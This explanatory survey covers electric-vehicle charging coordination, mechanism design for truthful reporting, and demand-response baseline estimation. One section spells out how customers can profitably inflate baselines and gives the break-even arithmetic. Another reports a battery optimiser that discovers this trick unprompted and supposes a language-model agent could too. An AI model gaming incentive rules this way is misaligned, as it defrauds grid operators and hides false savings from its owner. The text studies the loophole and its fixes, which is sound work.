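After five rounds, the load in every slot is within half a kilowatt of 70 kW. If α is 5, the factor is zero and the load is flat after one round. If α is 2.5, the factor is −1 and the load swings forever. Below 2.5, the swings grow until the cars reach their power limits.

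### Two ways of damping

*Decentralized Charging Control of Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles*, by Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, describes a scheme that penalises each car for differing from the average charging plan. The utility broadcasts its forecast of other demand and the cars' total planned demand. Each car returns the plan that minimises its bill plus the penalty. The utility adds up these plans and broadcasts the new total, and the process repeats until the plans stop changing.

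Their proof treats the population as infinite, so no single car affects the price. It shows that each round brings any two possible average plans closer together, so the process can settle on only one average plan. The proof requires the penalty to fall within a range that depends on how steeply the price rises with demand. Ma and colleagues warn that this condition may fail when the grid is near capacity and prices climb quickly, though this is less likely at night. In their simulation of the American Midwest on a summer day, with electric cars equal in number to about 30% of the region's vehicles, demand flattened within a few rounds. Demand also flattened with a penalty somewhat below the proven range, but it oscillated with a much smaller one.

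Gan, Topcu and Low, in *Optimal Decentralized Protocol for Electric Vehicle Charging*, use the penalty from the worked example, which compares a car's plan with its own previous plan. The utility broadcasts only the prices and each car returns only its new plan. They set α to half the number of cars and proved that each round lowers the sum of squares by at least

(number of cars) × (sum of all the squared changes in the cars' plans).

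The sum therefore cannot cycle, and it stops falling only at the optimum. The ten cars meet this bound exactly. When α is 5, each car changes its plan by −1.5, 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5 kW, and the squares of these changes add up to 5. The total for ten cars is 50, and ten times that is 500, which equals the drop in the sum of squares from 20,100 to 19,600.

For identical cars, a car's previous plan is the average plan, so the two penalties are the same and both methods reach the optimum. When the cars' needs differ, the penalty in the scheme of Gan and colleagues still shrinks to zero as the plans converge, so each car ends up minimising its true bill. Under the other scheme, a car whose plan differs from the average is still penalised at equilibrium, so the result is only close to optimal. Ma and colleagues found that this matters little when cars need different amounts of energy. In a simulated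 mix of cars needing 10, 15 or 20 kWh, total demand was still flat from 22:00 to 08:00.

Deadlines worsen the schedule more. When the four cars leave after slot 2 and the weight on the average-plan penalty is 5, the average plan shifts towards the early slots and the penalty draws the other six cars' plans towards it. Those six settle at 2, 4, 5 and 3 kW each, as if no car were leaving early, and the totals are 90, 82, 50 and 58 kW. The best schedule would have kept the transformer at 78 kW or less. This test is harder than the method was designed for, since Ma and colleagues gave every car the same charging period and left time constraints for later work.

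Gan and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated both methods on a Californian load profile with one electric car for every five households. When half the cars had to leave at 06:00, their method filled the overnight dip as well as the deadlines allowed, while the average-plan penalty pushed too much charging into the early hours. They also report that, for identical cars, their method takes one round and the other takes several, but this is weaker evidence about the methods because the two runs used different prices and penalty weights.

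Neither scheme requires the car to share its battery level or departure time, but the charging plans it proposes still reveal a good deal. If a car never proposes to charge after 05:00, the utility can guess when its owner leaves for work.

### Letting devices bid

A market can replace the rounds of negotiation with a single message per device. Each device submits a bid stating how much electricity it would use at each price, and the market operator finds the price at which demand fits supply. Suppose slot 1 has 30 kW to spare and each of the ten cars bids for 7 kW. Their maximum prices range from 10p to 28p per kWh, in steps of 2p. There is enough power for four cars, so the operator sets a price above 20p and no higher than 22p, and the four highest bidders charge.

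The market removes the need for negotiation, but each bid covers only the present interval. A water heater can calculate its bid from the temperature in its tank, whereas a car has to forecast whether a later slot will be cheaper, which depends on what the other cars do.

The best-known field test is the Olympic Peninsula Project, which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran in Washington and Oregon in 2006 and 2007 (Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues, 2007, *Pacific Northwest GridWise Testbed Demonstration Projects*). It was named after a region whose transmission lines were close to their limit. Its market set a new price every five minutes because heaters and air conditioners switch on and off about that often. The market included thermostats, water heaters, municipal water pumps and backup diesel generators, but no electric cars. Householders chose from a list of comfort settings,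 and the software used their choice to set how their devices responded to price.

Chassin and Kiesling (2008), in *Decentralized Coordination through Digital Technology, Dynamic Pricing, and Customer-Driven Control*, describe the market as a double auction, in which buyers and sellers bid at the same time and everyone trades at one price. Of 116 households, 30 bought at this changing price, and the others had a fixed price, a time-of-use price or no experimental price. Nobody risked any money, because all the households kept paying their usual electricity bills. The project gave those with an experimental price a cash account, deducted what they would have owed at that price, and let them keep what was left each quarter.

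The project capped imports from the wider grid at 1,500, 500 or 750 kW, depending on the season. Over the year, imports exceeded the cap in only one five-minute interval. Households were only partly responsible for this result. While the cap was 750 kW, generators supplied up to about 350 kW at the peak, whereas the home appliances under the market's control came to roughly 75 kW. The devices also did not share a feeder (the cable that supplies a neighbourhood). The project added up their readings as if they did, so the trial tested the market's arithmetic and the devices' responses, but not on a real shared cable.

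Hammerstrom and colleagues estimate that the market cut peak load by 5% under the 750 kW limit and 20% under the 500 kW limit. Heating and cooling also moved into the early morning, which surprised them because the thermostats could not forecast prices. The daily price pattern was enough to cause the shift. Under the 500 kW limit, heating and cooling in these homes used 14.2 kWh a day, against an estimated 12.2 kWh without the market. The highest average demand per home also rose, from 0.8 to 0.9 kW, even though the total peak fell, which is herding on a small scale.

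Households on the five-minute price paid an average of 4.9 cents per kWh, compared with 8.1 cents for those on the fixed price. Chassin and Kiesling credit this to automation that moved use into cheaper periods. Some of the gap may also come from forecast error, since the project based the fixed price on a forecast and wholesale prices may have turned out lower. The utility AEP Ohio later ran a double-auction programme, part of which closely followed the one on the Olympic Peninsula, according to IEEE Electrification Magazine (2016).

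### Late messages and late cars

Internet connections to the Olympic Peninsula devices were sometimes unreliable, but Hammerstrom and colleagues report that the devices nearly always worked well on their default settings until the connection was restored. Such gaps do fairly little harm in a five-minute market, because a lost message removes one bid from one interval.

A negotiation is more sensitive, because outdated information can make the load swing again. Suppose the ten cars always receive prices that are one round old. Setting α to 5 flattens the load in a single round when prices are current, but with the delay, the load in slot 1 keeps cycling through 85, 85, 70, 55, 55 and 70 kW. With α at 10, the cars adjust more slowly and so tolerate the delay better; the load overshoots but still settles at 70 kW. In a longer version of their paper under the same title, Gan, Topcu and Low (2012)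 extended the guarantee to cars that skip rounds or use outdated signals.

Late arrivals cause a different problem that no choice of α can solve. The basic method assumes that all the cars negotiate the day before and then keep to what they agreed. Suppose the ten cars have settled on the flat schedule and two more arrive at the start of slot 3, each needing 14 kWh by the end of slot 4. Both must charge at full power, so the street's load rises to 84 kW in the last two slots. Renegotiating doesn't help, because the remaining energy has to fit into the remaining two hours. If the coordinator had expected two late cars, it could have moved more charging into slots 1 and 2 and kept the load at 77 kW throughout.

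Gan and colleagues adapted their algorithm to run in real time. Ma, Hiskens and Callaway's *A decentralized MPC strategy for charging large populations of plug-in electric vehicles* also addresses imperfect forecasts. It uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the software plans the whole night, carries out the first step, then plans again with new information. Replanning limits the damage from a wrong forecast, but it can't undo earlier charging decisions.

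### Cars that ignore the rule

The guarantees also assume that every car runs the prescribed update, including the damping penalty. Drivers are not billed for that penalty, so software that served only the car's owner would leave it out. If every company did this, the cars would go back to jumping between the inner and outer slots.

Charging software can also misrepresent what a car's owner needs. Suppose one car keeps requesting 7 kW in each of the first two slots, whatever the price, although its owner is staying until morning. The other nine adjust, the total stays flat at 70 kW, and the first car is full two hours early at no extra cost. Two cars can do this without affecting the total, but if five do it, slot 1 reaches 85 kW and exceeds the transformer's limit. Higher prices in slot 1 would discourage this if the owners had to pay them, but not if the coordinator uses prices only to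 steer the negotiation. The coordinator can't distinguish such a car from one that is leaving early by looking at the messages.

In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks with Self-interested Agents*, each agent has a private cost for every possible outcome and may run the algorithm with a false cost instead. To address this, Zhong and Angeli (2025) add a payment that charges each agent for the extra cost its presence causes the others. To calculate the payments, the agents run the algorithm once all together and once more without each agent in turn, so ten cars need eleven runs.

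The extra negotiations let an agent act out of spite. It could behave honestly in the main negotiation but lie in the one that leaves out its neighbour, to raise the neighbour's payment. Zhong and Angeli prove that without a safeguard this can drive out all but one agent, which then decides the outcome alone. Their safeguard is a central check on whether an agent's replies across all the negotiations could come from a single cost function. If not, the agent pays a penalty that grows with the mismatch. Under their assumptions, an agent can then gain only a small amount by lying, and that amount shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds increases.

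A simulation tested the scheme on four electric cars over 24 hours, with 300 rounds in each negotiation. Each car did best when it used its true cost, and a car that tried to harm the others lost money faster than they did. Four cars is a very small test, and the work grows quickly as cars are added. A thousand cars would need 1,001 negotiations, each involving almost all of them. The central authority also sees every agent's proposed plans and marginal costs, so the scheme gives up much of the privacy that made negotiation attractive.

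More fundamentally, the proof covers only agents that choose their false costs before the negotiation starts and avoid anything that might trigger the check. It does not cover software that monitors the other cars' messages and adjusts its false costs from round to round, a case Zhong and Angeli leave to future work.

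## Getting drivers and fleets to report their needs truthfully

A coordinator can avoid some of the gaming that negotiation allows by asking each driver for a single report and computing the schedule itself. Drivers can still lie in that report. On the street with ten cars, the transformer can serve at most four cars that leave after slot 2. If four drivers need to leave then and two others falsely say they do to get priority, six cars compete for four places, and a driver who told the truth may leave with too little charge.

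El Amrani, Horel and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles*, simulated this temptation at a crowded charging station. When the station required no payments, a driver did better by claiming to be less willing to wait than they were.

Economists use the term private type for what a driver knows and the coordinator doesn't. It can include the departure time, the energy needed and how much the driver would pay for it. A mechanism turns the reported types into a schedule and payments. Besides truthful reports, designers usually want voluntary participation, meaning that no truthful driver ends up worse off than by staying out. They also want budget balance, meaning that the operator doesn't have to put in its own money.

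### Paying for the loss to others

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, each driver pays for the loss that their presence causes everyone else. Write vᵢ(x) for the value of schedule x to driver i, in pounds. The coordinator chooses the schedule x* with the highest total reported value. It also works out W₋ᵢ, the highest total the other drivers could have had if driver i had never turned up, and charges driver i

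mᵢ = W₋ᵢ − (the others' total value under x*).

The driver is left with vᵢ(x*) − mᵢ, which rearranges to

(total value of x* to everyone, including driver i) − W₋ᵢ.

Driver i's report has no effect on W₋ᵢ, so the driver can gain only by raising the total in brackets. If driver i tells the truth, the coordinator already picks the schedule with the highest total, so lying cannot raise it, whatever the other drivers report. A truthful driver also never loses by taking part, because the best total is at least W₋ᵢ, which the coordinator could always reach by leaving car i uncharged.

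Suppose there are two charging places tonight and three cars, whose drivers value a place at £10, £7 and £4. The first two win.

| Car | Value of a place | Others' value without this car | Others' value with it | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £7 + £4 = £11 | £7 | £4 | £6 |
| B | £7 | £10 + £4 = £14 | £10 | £4 | £3 |
| C | £4 | £17 | £17 | £0 | £0 |

If B's driver reports £5 or £50, B still wins and still pays £4. If the driver reports £3, C takes the place and B loses a gain of £3. The same reasoning applies to A's driver. C's driver could push out B by reporting £8, but would then pay £7 for something worth £4. If winners had to pay whatever they reported, A and B would both try to guess C's value and report just above it.

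Voluntary participation guarantees only that drivers do no worse than if they didn't charge at all, and many drivers would prefer an ordinary tariff. *Mechanism Design for Efficient Allocation of Electric Vehicles to Charging Stations* (Rigas, Gerding and colleagues, 2020) compared VCG payments with a fixed price in simulations using the real locations of charging stations in Athens. VCG served 1.5% more cars on average, but when the stations were crowded it left drivers worse off, because they paid more and the stations kept the extra profit. Under the fixed price, the system still used reported values to decide who could charge, so a driver who exaggerated could take a truthful driver's place without paying more.

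### Cars that come and go

The VCG calculation above, like the basic negotiation, assumes that everyone reports before anyone charges. When cars come and go throughout the evening, drivers can also mislead the coordinator by plugging in late or unplugging early.

In *Online Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging*, Gerding, Robu and colleagues (2011) designed an hourly auction in which each car can win one unit, an hour's charge. The driver's software reports how much each further unit is worth to the driver. Drivers don't have to announce a departure time, because the charger can detect when the car plugs in and unplugs. A driver can therefore fake a shorter stay but not a longer one.

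The obvious rule is to give each hour's power to the cars that value their next unit most. Take two hours with one unit each:

| Car | Present in | Value of first unit | Value of second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours 1 and 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | Hour 1 | 5 | – |
| 3 | Hour 2 | 2 | – |

Car 1 wins both units because it values the first at 10, against a rival's 5, and the second at 4, against car 3's 2. It has to pay at least 7 for the two, the sum of the values it outbids, because a lower price would reward drivers who exaggerate to win a single hour. For one unit it should pay no more than 2, because it could win one in hour 2 by outbidding car 3. After payment, its driver gains 10 + 4 − 7 = 7 from two units but 10 − 2 = 8 from one, and so would do better by hiding any interest in the second. Gerding and colleagues show that no payment rule can remove this incentive, so the allocation itself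 has to change.

To set a car's prices, Gerding and colleagues' mechanism reruns the auction without that car and records the lowest winning value in each hour of its stay. Sorted from low to high, these values become the prices of the car's first unit, second unit and so on. Car 1's prices are 2 and 5. It gets one unit for 2, but the auction withholds a second because its driver values it at 4, below the price of 5. Car 3 can't have that unit either, because its price is 4, the amount car 1's driver would pay, and car 3's driver values it at 2. Neither car gets the unit, although both could use it. Gerding and colleagues call this "burning" the unit, but the electricity remains available to the grid for other uses.

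Drivers can't gain by lying about values, because a car's own report never changes its prices and the car receives exactly the units that are worth their price to its driver. Faking a shorter stay doesn't help either, because it removes hours from the price list and can raise the remaining prices but never lower them. If car 1 unplugs after hour 1, its only price is 5 and its driver gains 5 instead of 8.

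The auction can also let a car charge first and take back any excess when the car leaves. Suppose cars 1 and 3 stay for a third hour, which has one more unit. If the auction withholds power immediately, it leaves the unit in hour 2 unused and gives car 1 the unit in hour 3. If it waits until departure, car 1 keeps the first two units, car 3 gets the third and nothing goes unused. Waiting also makes payments much easier to compute, because with immediate withholding the computation can grow exponentially with the number of cars. But a car may have to discharge quickly just as its driver wants to leave. In the worst cases, both versions still waste half the units.

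Gerding and colleagues simulated the auction with data from a British trial of 25 electric cars. The auction delivered more value to drivers than any fixed price, even one chosen with hindsight for each setting, and only slightly less than a scheduler that assumed drivers were honest. The University of Southampton's announcement, *New online mechanism for electric vehicle charging* (2011), reported that the auction could charge up to 40% more cars overnight in a neighbourhood of 200 homes. In *An Online Mechanism for Multi-Unit Demand* (2013), Robu, Gerding and colleagues extended the auction to chargers of different speeds and reported that it could support 50% more cars than random allocation at the same fuel cost. Random allocation is easy to beat, so the comparison with a fixed price is better evidence.

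All these results assume that each extra unit of electricity is worth no more than the last. That suits the modelled plug-in hybrids, which can burn petrol when the battery runs out, but not a fully electric car whose driver needs 14 kWh to get to work and gets little use from 7 kWh. For such cars, Rigas and colleagues describe a later mechanism that guarantees the charge by departure but leaves the timing flexible. The drawback, as Robu and colleagues point out, is that this mechanism needs a forecast, whereas theirs does not.

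### Paying drivers to leave later

The market that El Amrani and colleagues published in December 2025 lets the station delay a car's departure as well as schedule its charging. Each driver reports a preferred departure time, a desired charge, and how much they mind missing each. The driver's cost is

α × (hours of delay)² + β × (missing kWh)² + battery wear,

where α and β are the reported strengths of those two preferences. In the survey data behind the simulation, drivers wanted $31 on average to wait one hour. Under this formula, they would want $124 to wait two. An optimiser minimises the sum of these costs and the energy bill, and the drivers pay VCG charges. The model assumes that all the cars arrive together, that the station knows the day's electricity prices, and that drivers leave when it tells them to.

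In the simulation, five Nissan Leafs shared a station from 10:00 to 22:00. Keeping a car for another hour to sell its power could earn at most about $0.60, far less than the $31 its driver wanted, so the station delayed cars only when it couldn't charge them all on time. On one example day, a 15 kW limit caused no delays and a 10 kW limit caused an average delay of 24 minutes.

In this test, using truthful reports to learn each driver's own α, instead of relying on the average, cut total costs by only 0.15%, because nearly everyone in the survey had asked for a similar amount. When El Amrani and colleagues altered the data so that half the drivers didn't mind waiting and the rest minded about twice as much as before, the saving rose to 34%. An operator should therefore find out how much its drivers differ before building an elaborate mechanism to get truthful reports from them.

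Computing the best schedule is also hard. With 49 possible departure times per car, five cars have about 282 million combinations, and an exact method might have to check them all. The researchers used a faster approximate method whose schedules cost 2.4% more than the optimum on average. This weakens the truthfulness guarantee, because the VCG proof relies on the coordinator finding the best schedule. When it doesn't, a driver might gain from a lie that happens to lead it to a better schedule. The gain can't exceed the difference in cost between the coordinator's schedule and the best one, but 2.4% of the whole station's costs could be a large share of one driver's bill.

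Under VCG, the station can also end up paying a driver. In an example constructed by El Amrani and colleagues, a car arrives fully charged and lends its energy to the other cars, and the station pays its driver $104. The simulated station still made a profit on average, but the mechanism does not guarantee one.

### Reservations that the operator can't afford

Su, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations*, show how an operator can run a deficit when drivers trade charging sessions. Drivers book a day ahead, when they can only estimate their needs, and can exchange sessions the next day. Suppose driver 1 paid 2 to book the only session and now values it at 7. Driver 2 then arrives and values it at 10, so the session should go to driver 2. Under VCG, driver 2 pays 7, the value driver 1 loses, and driver 1 receives 10,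 the value driver 2 gains. The operator has collected 9 in total and paid out 10, so it loses 1.

A driver who sells energy stored in their car is in the same position as driver 1, because they own something that others want. VCG pays the seller the entire benefit that the buyers get from the sale, but the buyers pay only what the seller gives up. If nobody has paid a booking fee in advance, the operator has to cover the whole difference.

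Su and colleagues prove that no mechanism can simultaneously guarantee truthful reports, the most valuable use of every session, budget balance and a driver's right to keep a booking at no extra cost. They propose giving up the most valuable use. The operator would deal with drivers one at a time, for example in order of arrival. Each driver could keep the booking, or cancel it for a full refund and choose any free session at a listed price. Drivers gain nothing by lying because they take the option they like best. Apart from refunds, the operator never pays anyone. In the example, though, driver 1 keeps the session and driver 2 goes without, which wastes a value of 3. Two drivers who want each other's sessions may also be unable to swap.

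The truthfulness proof covers only the second day. The full refund also lets people book sessions they may not need and cancel them free of charge, so speculative bookings could fill the station. Su and colleagues have not yet simulated the scheme, so it's unclear how often these problems would matter.

### Offers at the plug

Sen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CONSENT*, took a different approach for an office building whose electricity bill depends partly on its highest power draw of the month. Their team at Nissan, Vanderbilt University and William & Mary designed software that makes each driver several offers on arrival. The driver says when they want to leave and how full the battery should be. An optimiser simulates possible arrivals and building loads for the rest of the day and prices that exact request. It also prices up to three more flexible versions, such as leaving up to 30 minutes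 later with up to 6.25% less charge. The driver picks one or charges elsewhere. The price is

energy cost − s × (expected saving to the building from this driver's choice),

where s is the share of the saving that the building passes on.

Sen and colleagues say their scheme guarantees that drivers can't gain by claiming to need an earlier departure or more charge than they do, that incentives never exceed what the building saves, and that nobody loses by taking part. They tested it in simulations using charging and building data from a Nissan site in California and a survey of 28 people at a university.

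| Scheme | Building's monthly cost | Drivers' price per kWh | Drivers turned away or refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated charging, free | $9,005 | 0 | – |
| Smart charging, free | $8,785 | 0 | – |
| Smart charging, fixed price | $8,457 | 17.8¢ | – |
| Smart charging, price based on the building's costs | $8,413 | 18.3¢ | – |
| Menu of offers based on earlier research | $8,479 | 15.7¢ | 35% |
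| CONSENT | $8,480 | 13.8¢ | 22% |

The main result is that CONSENT costs the building about 3.5% less than free smart charging. Most of that saving seems to come from drivers' payments. The building's cost appears to be net of these payments, since introducing a fixed price lowers it by $328 a month, exactly what drivers pay under that scheme. With CONSENT, the building saves $305 and drivers pay $254. The remaining $51 comes from better scheduling and from energy the building didn't have to supply to drivers who charged elsewhere.

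The building would do slightly better with a simple fixed price, though the simulation didn't let drivers refuse the fixed price. These gaps are small compared with the spread of about $2,170 in CONSENT's monthly cost, most of which probably comes from the building's own demand. Drivers have a stronger reason than the building to want CONSENT, since they pay 22% less per kWh than under the fixed price. That benefit depends on how much of the savings the building passes on. When it passed on only 10%, its own cost fell to $8,398, the drivers' price rose to 17.8¢ and refusals reached 27%.

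The guarantee against lying covers only drivers who overstate their needs in a single negotiation. It doesn't cover a driver who accepts a discount for staying late and then unplugs at the original time; in the model, every car leaves on schedule. It also doesn't cover repeated visits. Sen (2026), in *Scalable Uncertainty-Aware Decision Frameworks for Energy-Mobility Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that many drivers return day after day and proposes using their history to plan ahead. A driver who knew this could behave inflexibly for a few weeks to get better offers later.

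### Partners and false accounts

A truthful mechanism protects only against drivers who act alone. In the example with two charging places, A and B each pay £4 because C also wants a place. If they paid C's driver £2 to stay at home, their places would be free and all three drivers would be better off, at the operator's expense. A and B can also gain without C's help by registering as one fleet. The fleet displaces only C, who loses £4, so it pays £4 for both places instead of £8. This gives small fleets a reason to merge their accounts. With large fleets, joint buying may be the aim of the mechanism. Rigas and colleagues describe one that gets competing aggregators to report their energy needs truthfully to a coordinator, which then bids for all of them.

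A bidder can also gain by splitting one account in two when another bidder's need is all or nothing. Suppose a delivery firm must charge two vans to run its route, so it values the two places at £10 together and at nothing separately. A household with two cars values each place at £3. With honest reports, the firm wins. But if the household opens an account for each car and each account reports £10 for one place, the household wins both. Each account then pays nothing, because the other bidders get a total reported value of £10 whether or not it takes part. The household gets for free two places that are worth £6 to it and were worth £10 to the firm.

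Limiting each charger or car to one account wouldn't prevent this, since the household really has two cars. The operator would need to know that the same people pay for both. Even then, two neighbours could agree to make the same bids.

### Drivers who don't know when they will leave

A mechanism can reward honesty only about things the driver knows. Suppose an office worker usually leaves at 17:00, but about one day in ten has to collect a sick child at 15:00. A single departure time can't express this uncertainty. If the driver reports 17:00, the battery may be only half full when the child is sick. Reporting 15:00 is cautious rather than dishonest, but under VCG the driver may pay for priority that goes unused nine days out of ten, and the scheduler loses two hours of flexibility on each of those days.

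El Amrani and colleagues leave uncertain preferences to future work. Su and colleagues let drivers revise a booking the next day, but assume that drivers know exactly what they want by then. The auction of Gerding and colleagues handles uncertainty best, because drivers never have to report a departure time and their bill is settled when they unplug. But without departure times, the auction can't give priority to a car that is about to leave. If the office worker's colleague values the next hour's charge slightly more, the colleague's car charges first, even if it will be there all night.

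## Paying for demand reductions that really happened

The mechanisms described so far mostly charge drivers for electricity they take. An operator that requests turn-down has to pay for electricity that customers don't take, and no meter records that. It pays for

reduction = baseline − metered use,

and only the second number is a measurement. If a charger draws nothing at 18:00 on the evening of a request, the aggregator may have paused a car, or the driver may have been out. The meter shows zero either way.

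### Averaging past days

Grid operators usually estimate the baseline from the customer's own recent use at the same time of day, leaving out days with a request (an "event"). *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists the weekday rules of three American grid operators. CAISO in California averages the last ten days without an event. NYISO in New York averages the highest five of the last ten, and PJM, which covers much of the eastern US, averages the highest four of the last five.

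Suppose a delivery depot charged its vans between 18:00 and 19:00 on the last ten such days, with the most recent day on the right:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use (kWh) | 40 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 40 |

The depot's baseline is 50 kWh under California's rule, 59 under New York's and 55 under PJM's. If the depot ignores a request and uses the 50 kWh it would have used anyway, California credits it with no reduction, PJM with 5 kWh and New York with 9. Choosing the highest days makes sense if requests tend to come when demand is unusually high, because a plain average would then be too low. On an ordinary day, it leads to payment for reductions that didn't happen.

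CAISO also adjusts the baseline for the day of the event. It compares the customer's use in the couple of hours before the event with use in the same hours on the earlier days, then scales the baseline up or down by the same proportion, by at most 20% (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017, *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*).

A programme can overpay even if its baselines are right on average. Suppose the depot never responds to requests and is equally likely to use 30 or 70 kWh during an event, so its baseline is 50 kWh. It earns credit for 20 kWh on low days and nothing on high days. Many programmes don't charge for use above the baseline, so the depot is paid for an average of 10 kWh per event that it never saved. Wang and Tang cite a case study in which baseline errors alone led a utility to pay out at least half its revenue in rebates.

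An average baseline is especially inaccurate for a single car. A car that charges at 7 kW in the 18:00 hour on three evenings out of ten has a baseline of 2.1 kWh every evening. If the aggregator pauses it on a charging evening, the grid gains 7 kWh and the driver gets credit for 2.1. If the car is away, the driver still gets credit for 2.1 kWh. Across a thousand such cars the errors roughly cancel, since about 300 of them would have drawn 7 kWh each. But the total is only right if the aggregator has to enter every car. An aggregator that can see which cars are plugged in could enter only the absent ones and be paid for 2.1 kWh per car without reducing demand.

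Better statistical methods help less than one might expect when they use only the customer's own history. In *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services*, Sievers and Roozbehani (2026) tested a range of methods on smart-meter data from 50 buildings, to which they added simulated batteries. They measured the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimated and true values.

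| Method | Information used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the middle five of ten past days | Building's own past | 0.92 |
| Moving average | Building's own past | 0.83 |
| Best machine-learning method on own history | Building's own past | 0.72 |
| Average of similar buildings | Other buildings at the same moment | 0.18 |
| Weighted mix of other buildings | Other buildings at the same moment | 0.13 |
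| The same mix, plus recent readings | Other buildings and the building's own latest use | 0.08 |

Replacing the simple average with machine learning removes about a fifth of the squared error, and using data from similar buildings in the same hour removes about four fifths. A cold evening or a football final affects those buildings too, but doesn't show up in last week's records. Once an event has started, the method in the last row has to use its own estimates instead of the building's latest readings, because those readings include the building's response and would lower the baseline against which the reduction is measured. Taking the baseline from a control group also requires the operator to find and meter customers who receive no requests.

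### When inflation pays

These errors arise even when customers are honest. A customer can also raise the baseline on purpose by using more electricity on the days that count towards it. For example, suppose a programme uses California's ten-day average, and a customer pays $0.15 per kWh and can earn $1 for each kWh of reduction. The customer uses an extra 20 kW during the relevant hour on all ten days, which adds up to 200 kWh and costs $30. This raises the baseline by 20 kWh. In the next event, the customer returns to normal use and is paid $20 without having reduced it.

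| Events while the inflated days still count | Cost of extra electricity | Payment for false reduction | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30 | $0 | −$30 |
| 1 | $30 | $20 | −$10 |
| 2 | $30 | $40 | +$10 |
| 3 | $30 | $60 | +$30 |

Inflation pays from the second event. In general it pays once the number of events exceeds

(days that count towards the average) × (retail price) / (payment per kWh),

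which here is 10 × 0.15 / 1 = 1.5. Under New York's rule the customer needs to inflate only five of the ten days, the threshold falls to 0.75, and a single event is enough.

The inflated days drop out of the average after a while, so a customer who doesn't know when events will come has to keep inflating. Each ordinary day then costs 20 × $0.15 = $3 and each event day brings in $20. With p for the retail price and r for the payment per kWh, this is profitable if events fall on more than

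p / (r + p)

of days, or 13% at these prices. Emergency programmes rarely call that often. A distribution operator that asks for turn-down on most winter weekdays would be well above it.

Extra electricity that goes into a car or a battery need not be wasted, although the arithmetic assumes it is. A driver who would have charged at 02:00 can charge at 18:00 on the days that count towards the baseline. On a flat tariff this costs nothing, so the whole payment for the first event is profit, but on a time-of-use tariff it costs the difference between the peak and overnight prices.

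California's same-day correction lets customers inflate their baselines more quickly. Suppose a customer who normally uses 100 kWh an hour learns in the morning that an event is coming. Using 120 kWh in each of the two hours before the event costs an extra $6 and raises the baseline by 20 kWh, which is worth $20 the same day. Muthirayan and colleagues conclude that a customer in their model would always inflate by the full 20%. This would be hard to prosecute, because a sensible, honest driver also charges up before a request to stop charging.

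Wang and Tang studied the general case with a model in which a customer decides how much electricity to use each day, knowing that today's use affects future baselines. They proved that a customer who maximises their payoff uses at least as much as normal on ordinary days and no more than normal on event days. They fitted the model to one apartment's consumption and simulated 93 days, with events on about 30% of them. The simulated customer inflated the baseline more when the payment was higher. With seven days of history, inflation was lowest when the baseline averaged six or all seven days. Inflation almost disappeared when the baseline averaged all seven and the payment was half the retail price. An operator could copy those settings, but a payment that low would buy fewer real reductions.

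People have tried to game demand response programmes in practice. Wang and Tang mention a stadium that switched on all its lights in the daytime to raise its chances of a large rebate. Muthirayan and colleagues cite a 2013 report on two settlements with the US energy regulator over such attempts.

### Software that finds the loophole

Ellman and Xiao (2019) showed in *Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines* that a home battery's scheduling software can arrive at the same trick as turning on stadium lights, without a person thinking of it or ordering it. Their agent is an optimiser that uses model predictive control. Each day it replans the battery's charging over a horizon of, for example, a month, allowing for different possible sequences of event days. Its only objective is to minimise the customer's expected bill, counting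 electricity purchases as costs and export income and demand response payments as savings.

That calculation includes the baseline formula, because the software needs it to predict the payments. Under a ten-day average, one extra kWh tonight raises the baseline by 0.1 kWh for every event whose baseline includes tonight. If the software predicts two such events at $1 per kWh, the extra kWh earns 20 cents and costs 15, and the energy still in the battery offsets some of that cost. So the software charges the battery tonight. Nobody has told it to inflate the baseline, and nothing in the program distinguishes a real saving from a false one.

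Ellman and Xiao simulated a Honolulu home with solar panels and a battery, enrolled in a typical programme, and found that inflated use on other days could account for more than 66% of the average apparent reduction during events. An operator that thought it had bought 3 kWh might have got 1. The owner might never notice, since the house stays comfortable and the bill goes down.

This result comes from one simulated home, and the share would differ under other prices and rules, but the mechanism is general. A learned controller rewarded with revenue could find the same strategy by trial and error, although the payment comes several days after the extra use, which would slow the learning. A language-model agent asked to maximise income could work out the strategy by reading the programme's rules. Both are predictions based on how such agents operate, while the optimiser's result comes from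 an actual run.

A simple technical fix for this loophole is for the aggregator's scheduling software to treat the baseline as a fixed number, as some earlier studies of battery scheduling did. Raising the baseline then adds nothing to the benefit the optimiser calculates. An auditor could check for this by running the scheduler with and without the demand response payments and comparing its plans for ordinary days. But an aggregator that uses such software earns less than a competitor that doesn't, so the operator would have to require it.

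Replacing a fixed baseline formula with an adaptive one doesn't remove customers' incentive to manipulate their baselines. *Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (2023) considers an operator that learns customers' baselines while the programme is running, and notes that this gives customers a reason to interfere with the learning.

### Asking customers for their baseline

Muthirayan and colleagues do away with the estimate and ask each customer to report a baseline, under payments that make lying unprofitable. Their self-reported baseline mechanism covers only the electricity that a customer would be willing to give up for money. It works in five steps:

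1. Before each event, every enrolled customer reports how much of this electricity they plan to use and how much each kWh is worth to them.
2. The aggregator ranks customers by reported value and forms groups. Each group has enough low-value customers to deliver the whole reduction, and enough reserves to replace them. One group's reserves are the next group's first choice.
3. The aggregator picks a group at random, with lower odds for groups whose members report high values, and calls on its low-value customers.
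4. Each customer it calls earns a reward for every kWh below their reported baseline. The reward is the highest value reported by those the aggregator would have called if this customer were absent, minus the retail price.
5. Each customer it doesn't call pays a penalty, at least equal to the retail price, for every kWh by which their use falls short of their reported baseline.

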